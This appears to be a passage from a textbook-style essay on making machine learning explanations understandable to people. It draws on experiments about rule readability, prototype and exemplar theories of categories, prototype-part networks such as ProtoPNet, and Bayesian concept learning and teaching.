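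But a readable model does not always show which conditions were needed for a prediction. *No silver bullet* argues that the explanations people find by inspecting such models can contain any number of redundant features. Suppose one rule in a model says that smokers over 60 are at high risk, and another says that smokers aged 60 or under are at high risk. A 70-year-old smoker who reads the rule that applies to him will think his age mattered, although the model rates smokers of every age as high risk. *No silver bullet* recommends computing explanations without redundant features, which a program can do efficiently for some kinds of rule-based model.

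A decision set with 5,000 rules would be unreadable, so developers limit its complexity during training. They can limit the number of rules, the number of terms in each rule, or the overlap between rules, but any of these limits may make the model less accurate. Lage and colleagues wanted to find out which kinds of complexity hinder readers most, so that developers could simplify only where it helps. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* gives the fullest account of their experiments.

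The researchers wrote decision sets about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Under one rule, an alien that was either calm, or nodding on a sunny day, needed either spices, or vegetables with grains. In three tasks, participants worked out a recommendation themselves (*simulation*), checked a given recommendation (*verification*), and decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right (*counterfactual*).

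Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any question. The researchers asked participants to put accuracy first and speed second. The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the decision set | Medicine (seconds) | Recipes (seconds) |
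|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more "cognitive chunk" | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Writing chunks out in full instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |

A *cognitive chunk* here is a combination of conditions used as a unit in the decision set, with or without a name. Adding one chunk slowed people down about as much as adding five or six lines. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance, although developers had worked to reduce overlap between rules. The effects of line length and the number of lines were statistically significant in only one of the two domains. The paper's text identifies that domain as recipes, but its reported p-values suggest it was medicine.

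The comparison between chunks and lines is not quite fair. Participants could skip lines that did not apply, but Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that every chunk was needed for the answer. An extra chunk therefore added a step of reasoning, while an extra line mostly added something to scan. The result is a good reason to keep chains of reasoning short, but weaker evidence that new concepts in themselves make explanations harder to use.

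None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first, so harder rules took longer instead of causing mistakes. They expect a time limit would produce more errors. The task did affect accuracy, with people making more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation. This matters for supervision, because checking whether a model would treat someone differently if she were of another race is a counterfactual question.

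Lage and colleagues tested hand-written rules on people who had no stake in the answers, so the exact times will not apply to a doctor with a real patient. Lage and colleagues also cite studies with conflicting results on the effect of model size. In one, people found longer models of house prices harder to simulate accurately, but in others, larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

### Whether a new term repays its cost

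Naming a combination of conditions can shorten the rules that use it. An earlier study by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of an alien that is "checking the news or coughing". A decision set can repeat the whole phrase wherever it applies, or define it once as "windy" and use that word afterwards. The group expected the name to save time because a familiar chunk takes up only one place in working memory, but people in the 2019 experiments were 8 to 13 seconds faster without the name (see the table).

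So the new names were not worth the extra effort. Part of the reason may be that a name shortens an explanation only if it is used often enough. Writing out a combination of k terms n times takes nk terms. Naming it takes k + 1 terms for the definition and n for the uses, which is shorter only if (n − 1)(k − 1) is greater than 2. "Windy" replaces two terms, so it would have to occur at least four times, but in the 2019 experiments each named chunk appeared only twice. Every question was also about a different alien, so people had no chance to get used to a definition before they had to learn another.

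Names help more when people already know what they mean. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a study by Ute Schmid and colleagues, who asked people questions about a family tree and gave them differently structured definitions of relations such as "great-grandfather". A definition of "great-grandfather" is shorter if it can use "grandparent", which everyone already knows. Lage and colleagues summarise the result as showing that recognisable intermediate terms can sometimes make people faster. *On Cognitive Preferences* concludes that such terms must mean something to the user. It adds that the idea was hard to test because no system at the time could learn deeply structured rules for realistic problems.

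If a model concept has no everyday name, whether to give it a new name or describe it in full probably depends on how often a person will use it. A radiologist who checks the same classifier every day for a year may save time by learning a new word for a pattern it responds to. A patient who wants to know the reason for one diagnosis would do better with a full description of the pattern.

More recent work judges an explanation by what people can do after reading it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adopts a standard that Donald Michie proposed in 1988, under which a system achieves *ultra-strong* machine learning if it can teach people what it has learned and make them measurably better at the task than they would otherwise be. By this standard, a rule succeeds only if it improves people's performance, regardless of its length. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations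 written by large language models were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about. Fluent wording is evidently not enough, though newer language models may do better.

### Categories without a definition

In all of these experiments, the experimenters defined the categories by rules. Many everyday categories do not seem to have such a rule. The standard example is "game", which Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In chess, two players compete to win, but patience has only one player, and a child who throws a ball against a wall cannot win or lose. Wittgenstein found no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family.

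If he is right, "game" is a counterexample to the classical view, which requires conditions that every member meets. A rule might still describe games, though. In Type IV, an object belongs to category A if it has at least two of three properties. No single property is necessary or sufficient, so the category has the family structure that Wittgenstein described, but a rule with five literals still defines it. Any finite category has a rule, because a list of its members is a kind of rule. The idea that people use rules is therefore informative only if the rules are short enough to learn.

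Rules for family-like categories quickly become long. "At least five of these ten features" covers 252 combinations of five, and someone would still have to choose the ten features for "game". People learn the word without doing this, and most could not give a definition that survives a few counterexamples.

Some of the categories that models deal with have definitions. A bank may define a late payment as one that arrives more than 30 days after the due date, and a rule is then the natural explanation. Zebras, like games, are hard to define. "Striped and four-legged" also describes a tiger, and it excludes a rare white zebra with no visible stripes. Adding conditions and exceptions would fix these cases, but photographs of zebras half hidden in grass would need still more. Someone who fits a decision set to a zebra classifier therefore has to choose between a short rule that is wrong about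 some photographs and a longer one that few people would read to the end.

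## Concepts as prototypes and remembered examples

Someone who has no rule for "zebra" can still recognise one by comparing it with the zebras she knows. She might compare it with a *prototype*, a summary of what zebras are usually like, or with *exemplars*, particular zebras she remembers. Either way, she could explain her answer by pointing to a picture instead of stating a rule. Some machine learning models similarly output example pictures to explain their classifications. Whether this helps depends on which pictures are used, and on whether the viewer and the model compare them by the same features.

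### Typical members

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others, even though all of them fit its definition equally well. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students looked at 540 pairs of an item and a category and judged whether the item belonged, then repeated the task in a second session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about less clear cases such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

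Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tried to explain what makes a member typical of its category. They used six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, with 20 members each. Other people had already rated how well each member fitted their idea of the category. Rosch and Mervis asked 400 students to list the members' attributes. An attribute scored one point for every member that had it, so an attribute shared by 15 of the 20 vehicles was worth 15 points. A member's *family resemblance* was the total score of its attributes.

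The members with the highest family resemblance totals were also the most typical. Rosch and Mervis ranked the members of each category on both measures, and the correlations between the two rankings ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Typical members also tended to belong less clearly to other categories. Familiarity seems to matter less, since *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, notes that people see rugs as often as tables, yet a table is much more typical furniture.

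Almost no attribute applied to all 20 members of a category, but the five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and 0. People who heard about the results often insisted that the members of a category must have many attributes in common, even when they could not name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, which makes definitions seem more plausible than they are.

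People may know the rule that defines a category and still find some cases more typical than others. Levering and Kurtz describe a 1983 study by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman in which people considered 4 a better example of an even number than 34, although both fit the exact definition equally well. Differences in typicality therefore do not show that a category has no definition.

### A pattern nobody had seen

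Rosch and Mervis described the structure of categories and did not claim to know what people store in memory. Experiments with artificial categories seemed to answer that question. In *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, Posner and Keele (1968) made each category from a prototype pattern of dots, moving the dots to produce distorted versions. People learned to sort the distorted versions without seeing the prototypes.

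When people first saw the prototype, they classified it more easily than other new patterns from the same category. They seemed to have worked out and stored the average of the patterns they had learned. But Posner and Keele could not tell whether people had worked out the average while learning or only when they saw the prototype. In the second case, people might have stored only the individual patterns.

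They also found that people who had learned from more varied patterns were better at classifying new, highly distorted patterns. This suggests that someone teaching a category should not show only examples close to the average.

### Remembered examples

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify a new thing by remembering similar things and their categories, without using a summary of each category. The evidence for a category is the new thing's total similarity to the remembered members of that category, divided by its total similarity to everything remembered.

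Medin and Schaffer's theory calculates the similarity of two items by multiplying their similarities on each feature. Suppose that each feature on which two cards differ multiplies their similarity by 0.3. Cards that differ in one feature have a similarity of 0.3, and cards that differ in three have a similarity of only 0.027. One very similar card therefore counts for more than several moderately similar ones. Multiplication also lets one difference outweigh many resemblances. Medin and Schaffer give the example of mannequins, which look like people in many ways but are not considered people because they are not alive.

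Typical prototype models add up the features instead. To find out which approach is right, Medin and Schaffer had 32 people learn nine cards showing shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. In the table, each feature has the value 1 or 0, and the last column gives the average number of errors people made on each card while learning.

| Category | Colour | Form | Size | Number | Errors |
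|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.9 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.8 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |

Category A's prototype is 1111, since 1 is the more common value of every feature. The card 1110 differs from it in one feature and 1010 in two, so a prototype model predicts that 1110 is easier. But 1110 is one feature away from two cards in category B, while 1010 is one feature away from two cards in category A and from none in B. If similarity is multiplied by 0.3 for each differing feature, the evidence for A under the exemplar account is 0.71 for 1110 and 0.85 for 1010. People made fewer errors on 1010, as the exemplar account predicts.

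The result is good evidence against models that only add up features, though it has limits. Only 19 of the 32 people completed a round of all nine cards without an error in the 16 rounds allowed. In a later test, people also said they had seen 87% of the new cards before, which is surprising if they were relying on memories of particular cards. Medin and Schaffer allow for this by assuming that memories can be incomplete. Someone testing whether colour matters, for instance, may store little about size.

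Their theory can also explain the results that seemed to require a prototype. The average dot pattern is usually close to many remembered patterns and far from those in other categories, so people should classify it well even if they have never computed an average. People also forget the patterns they studied faster than they lose the ability to classify the prototype. Medin and Schaffer explain this by treating forgetting as a blurring that makes all remembered items more alike. In one of their examples, a studied item and a new one both start at about 90% correct. After blurring, the studied item falls to about 65% and the new one to 69%, because classifying the studied item had relied more on an exact memory of it.

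### The generalized context model

Robert Nosofsky extended this theory to features that vary by degree, such as size in centimetres. His *generalized context model* has three steps. The first is to calculate the distance between a new item x and each remembered item y:

d(x, y) = Σ w_m |x_m − y_m|,

where x_m and y_m are the items' values on feature m, and w_m is the share of attention that the feature receives. The second step turns distance into similarity:

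s(x, y) = e^(−c·d(x, y)),

so similarity is 1 for identical items and falls exponentially as they move apart. The *sensitivity* c sets how fast it falls. The third step gives the probability that a person puts x in category A, which is A's share of the total similarity:

P(A | x) = Σ s(x, a) / Σ s(x, y),

where the upper sum runs over the remembered members of A and the lower one over all remembered items. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explains how the model relates to Medin and Schaffer's. Adding distances and then taking the exponential is the same as multiplying the similarities for the separate features.

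Suppose items differ in only one feature, so each is a point on a line, and let c be 1. The new item is at 0. Category A has members at 1 and 3, and category B has two members at −2. The average of A is 2 and the average of B is −2, so a model that compares the new item with the averages favors neither category. In the exemplar model, the total similarity to A is e^(−1) + e^(−3), or about 0.418, and the total similarity to B is 2e^(−2), or about 0.271. The probability of A is therefore 0.418 / (0.418 + 0.271), or about 0.61. A is more probable because similarity falls more between distances 1 and 2 than between distances 2 and 3.

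The probability of A also depends on the sensitivity, c. If c is 0.1, the probability is about 0.50, almost the same as for a model that uses averages. If c is 3, it is about 0.91, because it depends almost entirely on the nearest remembered item.

The attention weights let the model ignore irrelevant features. When learning the six category types, people could do this with shapes but much less easily with patches of colour. Nosofsky and Palmeri fitted ALCOVE, an exemplar model that learns its attention weights from feedback, to their results with colours. The version that fitted best did not learn to shift attention. It predicted the order of difficulty of the six types exactly and accounted for 94.2% of the variation in error rates. In earlier work, ALCOVE with attention learning switched on had fitted the results with shapes.

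### What separates the two accounts

Both accounts predict that people will find typical members easy to classify, so that result would not favour either one. Their predictions differ for items that are far from their category's average but close to one of its members, or close to the average but also close to members of another category. Medin and Schaffer designed their cards to include such items, and the results favoured the exemplar account.

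The dispute is partly about how much can be concluded from those cards. Many later experiments used the same arrangement of five items in one category and four in the other, and people can memorise nine items. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda reanalysed 30 sets of results from this arrangement in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000). Pure prototype models fitted the results poorly because people were especially good at classifying the items they had studied. But a model that combined a prototype with simple memorisation of those items fitted about as well as an exemplar model. People may rely more on the average when a category is large and its members cluster clearly around that average.

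Research on memory loss has not settled the matter either. In 1993, Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire reported that patients with amnesia could sort new dot patterns into categories about as well as other people but were worse at recognising patterns they had already seen. This suggested that the brain stores knowledge of categories separately from memories of their members. Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 1998 that a single exemplar model could produce both results if the patients were less sensitive to differences between patterns in memory. Less precise memories might be enough to tell which group a pattern belongs to but not whether that exact pattern had appeared before.

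Many psychologists now think that people use both prototypes and remembered examples. Levering and Kurtz describe models that combine rules with remembered examples. They also describe a model by Love, Medin and Gureckis (2004) that groups instances into as many clusters as the category needs. With one cluster it works like a prototype model, and with a cluster for every instance it works like an exemplar model. The cluster model suggests that someone explaining a classifier with pictures should choose a few per category, and more for categories whose members vary a lot.

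### Explaining a group by one of its members

*The Bayesian Case Model* by Been Kim, Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah (2014) applies this idea to data without labels. The model sorts instances into clusters and describes each cluster by a prototype and a *subspace*, the set of features that matter for that cluster. The prototype is a real instance from the data. A cluster of recipes might have a chili recipe as its prototype and a few of the recipe's ingredients as its subspace. The model finds the clusters, prototypes and subspaces together, so the prototype is part of how it represents the cluster rather than an illustration added afterwards.

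Kim, Rudin and Shah tested the explanations on 24 people, who answered 384 questions in total. Each question listed a recipe's ingredients but not its name, and the participant decided which cluster the recipe belonged to. Some cluster descriptions came from the Bayesian Case Model and listed the ingredients of the prototype recipe. Others came from latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method for finding topics in text, and listed the cluster's most representative ingredients. Participants answered about 86% of the questions correctly with the prototypes and about 71% with the representative ingredients.

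Both kinds of description listed ingredients without naming a dish, so the difference probably arose because a real recipe shows which ingredients occur together. Flour, eggs and chocolate in one recipe suggest brownies, whereas a list of common ingredients may mix several dishes. This resembles Medin and Schaffer's point that a combination of features can be informative even when the separate features are not. But people know enough about recipes to guess the missing name. Showing one patient as the prototype might help people much less with a cluster of blood test results.

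### Why typical cases alone mislead

Yeh and colleagues describe methods that choose representative training instances to explain an existing model. A viewer may wrongly assume that the other instances are like the ones she sees. In Rosch and Mervis's results, for example, a car, a truck, a bus, a motorcycle and a train share 36 attributes. Someone who saw only those five might expect other vehicles to have the same attributes, but few would apply to an elevator or a pair of skates, which Rosch and Mervis's students also treated as vehicles.

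Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo proposed a remedy in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016). Their method, MMD-critic, first chooses prototypes that match the overall distribution of the data as closely as possible. Then it looks for *criticisms*, instances that the prototypes represent badly. For each instance x, it calculates

f(x) = (average similarity of x to all the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes),

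and picks instances for which f(x) is far from 0, with an extra term that stops it from picking several criticisms of the same kind.

For example, suppose four photographs lie on a line, at −1, 0, 1 and 6, and that similarity is e^(−distance). If the method may choose only one prototype, it chooses the photograph at 0. The value of f is then about 0.01 at −1 and 1 and about 0.25 at 6, so the photograph at 6 becomes the first criticism. A viewer who sees the photographs at 0 and 6 knows that the category extends beyond the typical case.

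In a small pilot study, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo found that criticisms helped people assign pictures of animals to the right groups. Posner and Keele found that varied examples prepare people better for unusual new ones, which is consistent with this result, but they did not test explanations of models.

Criticisms can still miss a rare subgroup. In the example, the value of f at 6 is roughly that photograph's share of the data, one in four. If there were 33 photographs at each of the other three points, that share would fall to one in a hundred, and f would be about 0.01 at 6 but about 0.13 at −1 and 1, so the method would pick ordinary photographs first. A supervisor looking for failures on a small group of patients would therefore do better to ask for examples from that group than to wait for the method to pick one. MMD-critic also describes only the data unless someone applies it to a model's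 activations or errors, so the classifier may be right about the unusual instances it picks.

### Networks that compare parts of pictures

The methods above choose whole instances. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), instead classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. It might match a bird's head to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow in a training photograph and show the viewer both.

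The network first turns a photograph into a grid of activations, with one list of numbers for each region of the picture. Each class has several prototypes, which are lists of the same length. For each prototype, the network finds the region whose activations are closest to it, and converts the distance d into a similarity score,

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is 0. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities. During training, the network repeatedly replaces each prototype with the activations of the nearest region from a training photograph of the same class, which is why it can show a real picture of every prototype.

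Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 species of bird, with ten prototypes per species. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same kind. The explanation is part of the calculation, so the number of points reported for a patch is the number the network actually used. Yeh and colleagues point out, however, that developers have to build such a model from the start and cannot use it to explain an arbitrary existing network.

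ProtoPNet compares new pictures with stored ones, but it adds the results instead of multiplying them. A bird with the wrong beak for a species loses the points for the beak but can still be assigned to that species if its wings and tail match well enough. Adding makes the score easy to read, but the result can differ from human judgement because a person may treat a single difference as decisive, as Medin and Schaffer's mannequin example shows.

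### Whether the viewer and the model see the same likeness

A prototype picture shows two patches that the network compared, but not which of their properties the similarity score depended on, so a viewer has to guess. She may think it was the yellow beak in both patches, when the network responded to the blurred leaves behind it.

The generalized context model quantifies this difficulty. Suppose a new patch matches a prototype of class A in shape but differs from it by 2 units in hue. It matches a prototype of class B in hue but differs from it by 2 units in shape. If the sensitivity is 1, an observer who gives 90% of her attention to shape and 10% to hue will choose A with a probability of e^(−0.2) / (e^(−0.2) + e^(−1.8)), or about 0.83. With the weights reversed, the probability is about 0.17. Two observers with these opposite weights will therefore usually disagree, even if they remember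 the same examples. Someone who knows a network's prototypes but not its weights does not know how it will classify the next picture.

Adrian Hoffmann, Claudio Fanconi and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). They made changes to a bird photograph that people could hardly see, and ProtoPNet then matched a prototype of a head to the bird's stomach. They also found that JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves faint traces in the picture, changed the network's similarity scores even though the pictures still looked alike to people. Deliberate tampering may be rare, but compressed photographs are common.

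In the HIVE study by Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues (2022), nearly 1,000 participants judged explanations from four methods. Two used prototypes (ProtoPNet and a related model, ProtoTree) and two used heatmaps. Participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. When they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to choose the right one, they succeeded only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures combine all four methods, so they are not evidence that prototypes are worse than heatmaps. But participants also rated how similar the matched patches were, and their ratings often differed from the network's.

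The first of these results should worry anyone who supervises a model, because supervisors need explanations most when the model is wrong, and a plausible pair of patches can persuade them to accept the error. But the task was hard, since few people can tell similar bird species apart. An ornithologist might notice a bad match that a volunteer would miss, and a volunteer might do better with familiar objects.

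One reply is to tell the viewer what the similarity depends on. In *This Looks Like That, Because...*, Meike Nauta, Annemarie Jutte and colleagues (2021) changed the hue, saturation, contrast, texture or shape of a picture and measured how much the similarity score changed. The explanation can then show, for example, that a prototype responds to colour and hardly at all to shape. This is roughly the information that attention weights provide in the psychological model. But it covers only the properties that the researchers thought to change, so it might still miss the blurred leaves.

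Another reply is to train the network to judge similarity more as people do. PIP-Net, which Nauta, Jörg Schlötterer and colleagues presented in 2023, learns from pairs of altered copies of the same photograph. It is trained to assign the same prototype to matching regions in both copies, which discourages it from relying on differences that people would ignore. Again, this helps with the alterations that developers include in training but may not help with others.

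People can also remove prototypes that look wrong. Retraining a ProtoPNet after every complaint is slow and may not fix the problem. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Jon Donnelly, Zhicheng Guo and colleagues (2025) instead compute many versions of the network that are about equally accurate on the training data. When a user rejects a prototype, their system can quickly find a version that doesn't use it. They used the system to remove a bias they had deliberately put into a bird classifier, and to correct a skin cancer classifier. The user still has to notice which prototypes are bad, which is easier when the problem is a ruler beside a mole than when it is a trace of image compression.

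*Birds look like cars* by Hubert Baniecki and Przemysław Biecek (2025) shows that the displayed pictures don't guarantee a trustworthy explanation. They manipulated prototype-based networks to classify birds by their similarity to pictures of cars. A viewer would notice that a car was the wrong prototype for a bird, but she might well have found the explanation convincing if the substituted prototypes had been other birds.

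## Learning a concept from a few examples

Suppose the user who asked about the zebra photograph gets five image patches that produced similar activations in the classifier, without a word such as "stripes" to describe them. As with ProtoPNet's prototypes, she has to guess which property matters. Stripes, thin lines, strong contrast and fur all fit the five patches equally well, so she can't identify the right one by logic alone.

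People make guesses of this kind all the time, often with some confidence. In the late 1990s, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a mathematical account of how they do it. The account predicts fairly precisely what a viewer will conclude from a handful of examples and when that conclusion will be wrong.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum used a game in which a computer program accepts some numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the others. The player sees one or more accepted numbers and judges how likely the program is to accept others. A program that accepts 16 might accept all powers of two, all even numbers, all square numbers, or all numbers between 10 and 20.

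Each possibility is a *hypothesis*, which in this account is just a set of numbers. The player starts with a *prior* probability P(h) for each hypothesis h, which is how plausible she finds it before seeing any examples. After n examples, the probability of h is proportional to

P(h) × (1/|h|)^n,

where |h| is the number of members in the set. If the set lacks any of the examples, its probability is 0.

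The term 1/|h| comes from assuming that the examples are random draws from the numbers the program accepts. A program that accepts the 50 even numbers has a 1 in 50 chance of giving 16 as its example, while one that accepts only the six powers of two from 2 to 64 has a 1 in 6 chance. After 16 alone, the evidence favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 8 to 1. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. All four examples fit "even numbers", but a program that accepted every even number would be unlikely to give four powers of two. Tenenbaum calls this preference for small sets, which grows exponentially with the number of examples, the *size principle*.

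To predict whether the program will accept another number, the player adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. The table shows this calculation for a player who considers only three hypotheses and initially finds them equally plausible.

| Hypothesis | Members | Probability after 16 | Probability after 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 0.58 | 0.9998 |
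| Square numbers | 10 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.07 | 0.0002 |

After seeing only 16, she should think the program accepts 8 with probability 0.65, because 8 is both a power of two and even. The probability is 0.35 for 9 and 0.07 for 10. After seeing all four examples, she should be almost certain that the program accepts 32 and rejects 10.

Tenenbaum's model had 5,083 hypotheses. A few were mathematical properties, such as being prime or ending in a particular digit, and the rest were runs of consecutive numbers. He compared its predictions with the judgements of eight people, who rated how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong to the same concept as the examples. After a single example, their ratings varied only mildly. Given 16, they thought 8 more likely than 9 or 6, and 17 more likely than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was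 a power of two and close to 0 if it was not. But after 16, 23, 19 and 20, the ratings fell gradually, dropping below one half about two or three numbers beyond the examples.

The formula produces all of these patterns. No mathematical property in the model covers 16, 23, 19 and 20, but many runs of consecutive numbers do, and they are nearly the same size. The run from 16 to 23 has eight members and the run from 15 to 24 has ten, so four examples favour the shorter run by only about 2.4 to 1. The probability is therefore spread over many such runs, and the average slopes gently downwards.

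This offers a new view of the dispute between rules and remembered examples. People seem to follow a rule when one small set has nearly all the probability, and to judge by similarity when many overlapping sets share it. Tenenbaum tested a version of the model for each extreme. The version that ignored the sizes of the sets, and so measured only similarity, accounted for 74% of the variation in people's ratings (R² = 0.74). The version that always chose the smallest consistent set, and so followed only a rule, had an R² of 0.47. The full model had an R² of 0.91.

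The study tested only eight people, and Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses himself and adjusted two numbers in the prior. He suggests that the brain might approximate the calculation with separate processes for rules and for similarity, but he does not claim that people actually carry it out.

People are unlikely to go through 5,083 hypotheses, and Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, found that far fewer may be enough. He had a language model read the example numbers and propose hypotheses in words, such as "numbers ending in 6", then weighed the proposals with Bayes' rule. With 50 to 100 proposals and a prior fitted to human ratings, the predictions came very close to the judgements of Tenenbaum's participants. Because those judgements were averaged over eight people, Ellis thinks each person may have needed only a couple of dozen hypotheses.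 The Bayesian step seems to matter, because GPT-4 gave answers quite unlike people's when Ellis asked it directly whether a number belonged. Ellis limits his claim to abstract concepts that are easy to put into words, which leaves out most of what a viewer might notice in an image patch.

### Learning a word from three pictures

Pictures of objects produce similar results. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 adults photographs labelled with made-up words such as "fep" and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 objects. The adults saw either one example, such as a Dalmatian, or three, which might be three Dalmatians, three kinds of dog or three kinds of animal. Xu and Tenenbaum also tested vegetables and vehicles, and averaged the results.

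After one example, people chose 76% of the other objects from the same basic-level category, such as a Labrador and a basset hound. After three examples of the same narrow type, such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16% of those objects. The two extra Dalmatians are consistent with "fep" meaning dog, so a learner who only ruled out hypotheses that didn't fit would have learned nothing from them. Xu and Tenenbaum say that people notice a "suspicious coincidence", since three random dogs would rarely all be Dalmatians. When the three examples were different kinds of dog, people extended the word to 91% of the basic-level matches, and when they were different animals, to 87% of the remaining animals.

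Three- and four-year-olds did much the same in two experiments with 36 children each. The second experiment separated the number of examples from the number of times a child heard the word. Some children saw a single object named three times and accepted 40% of the basic-level matches. Others saw three similar objects named once each and accepted 6%. The difference evidently came from the number of different examples, since both groups heard the word three times.

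Tenenbaum reports an R² of 0.98 for the full model on a word-learning task of the same design, against 0.83 for similarity alone and 0.76 for rules alone. The 0.98 makes the model look a little better than it is, because he built its hypotheses from the participants' own judgements of how similar the objects were. The drop from 76% to 16% is more convincing evidence because it does not depend on such fitting.

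If people read explanations in the same way, a set of nearly identical pictures will make them think of a narrow category. Someone who sees five Dalmatians would conclude that the network responds to Dalmatians, even if it responds to all dogs and the five pictures happen to produce similar activations. Seeing more Dalmatians would make that person more confident in the wrong conclusion.

She can also only arrive at a hypothesis she is willing to consider. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who found every possible set equally plausible would never generalise, since the smallest set that fits the examples is always the examples themselves. People learn quickly because they consider only a few sets that seem natural. Suppose the program in the number game accepts every power of two except 32. Someone who sees it accept 16, 8, 2 and 64 will be almost certain that it accepts 32, and seeing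 it accept 4 as well will make her more certain. A network may group images in an equally unnatural way, and examples alone can then make a viewer confident of the wrong answer.

### Where the examples come from

The size principle makes sense only if the examples are a random sample of the concept, a condition stated in an earlier paper by Tenenbaum, *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*. Suppose a learner picks the objects herself and someone tells her which ones belong, as in the card experiments of Bruner and his colleagues. Her positive examples may all be Dalmatians only because she kept picking Dalmatians. When the learner picks the objects, the term 1/|h| drops out of the formula, and further examples help only by ruling out hypotheses.

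In Tenenbaum's experiment, six people saw between 2 and 50 random examples of healthy people's insulin and cholesterol levels, shown as dots on a screen. They drew a rectangle around what they took to be the full healthy range. The rectangle extended further beyond the dots when the dots were widely spread, and less far when there were many.

For a single measurement, and a learner with no expectations about how wide the range is, the model reduces to a short formula. If n examples span a range r, the probability that a value lying a distance d outside them also belongs is

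1 / (1 + d/r)^(n − 1).

If two healthy people have cholesterol levels of 180 and 200, the probability that a level of 210 is also healthy is 0.67. If five healthy people have levels ranging from 180 to 200, the probability drops to 0.20. If the five levels range from 160 to 200 instead, it is 0.41, because more varied examples suggest a wider category.

The example pictures in an explanation are usually not a random sample. A method may show the patches that activate the network most strongly, and these can share features that weaker cases lack. The strongest patches for a stripe detector might all have thin, sharp stripes, although the network also responds to blurred stripes and to fences. A viewer who treats the patches as a random sample will reasonably conclude that the stripes have to be thin and sharp. It would help to show her patches from the whole range of activations, or at least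 to tell her how the method picked them.

### Choosing examples that teach

People draw predictable conclusions from examples, so someone can choose examples that lead them to a particular conclusion. In *Bayesian teaching*, a program does this by simulating the learner, working out what she would infer from each possible set of examples, and favouring the sets that lead her to the truth.

The player with three hypotheses can learn more from one well-chosen example than from two that are true but badly chosen. Suppose the program accepts all even numbers. If she sees 16, she gives "even numbers" a probability of 0.07. Adding 64 lowers it to 0.01, because 64, like 16, is both a power of two and a square. But if she sees only 6, the probability is 1, because neither of the other sets contains 6.

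Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, applied the method to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. What they wanted people to learn was the label that ResNet-50 gives to a picture, whether or not it is the right one. If d is the picture and y is the classifier's label for it, the probability of choosing a set of examples E is

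P(E | y, d) ∝ f(y | d, E),

where f is the probability that the simulated learner predicts the label y after seeing E.

Each participant saw a series of pictures, each with two possible labels, and predicted which label the classifier had given. For example, one picture showed a barn, the options were "barn" and "flagpole", and the classifier had said "flagpole". Some participants also saw two example pictures for each label, chosen to be helpful, and saliency maps over all the pictures. Participants weren't told whether their predictions were right. Yang and colleagues deliberately included twice as many of the classifier's errors as correct answers, so someone who always chose the true label would predict only 33% of the classifier's answers, compared with 50% for someone guessing at random.

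| Share of the classifier's answers that people predicted | No explanation (76 people) | Examples and saliency maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Pictures the classifier got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Pictures the classifier got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

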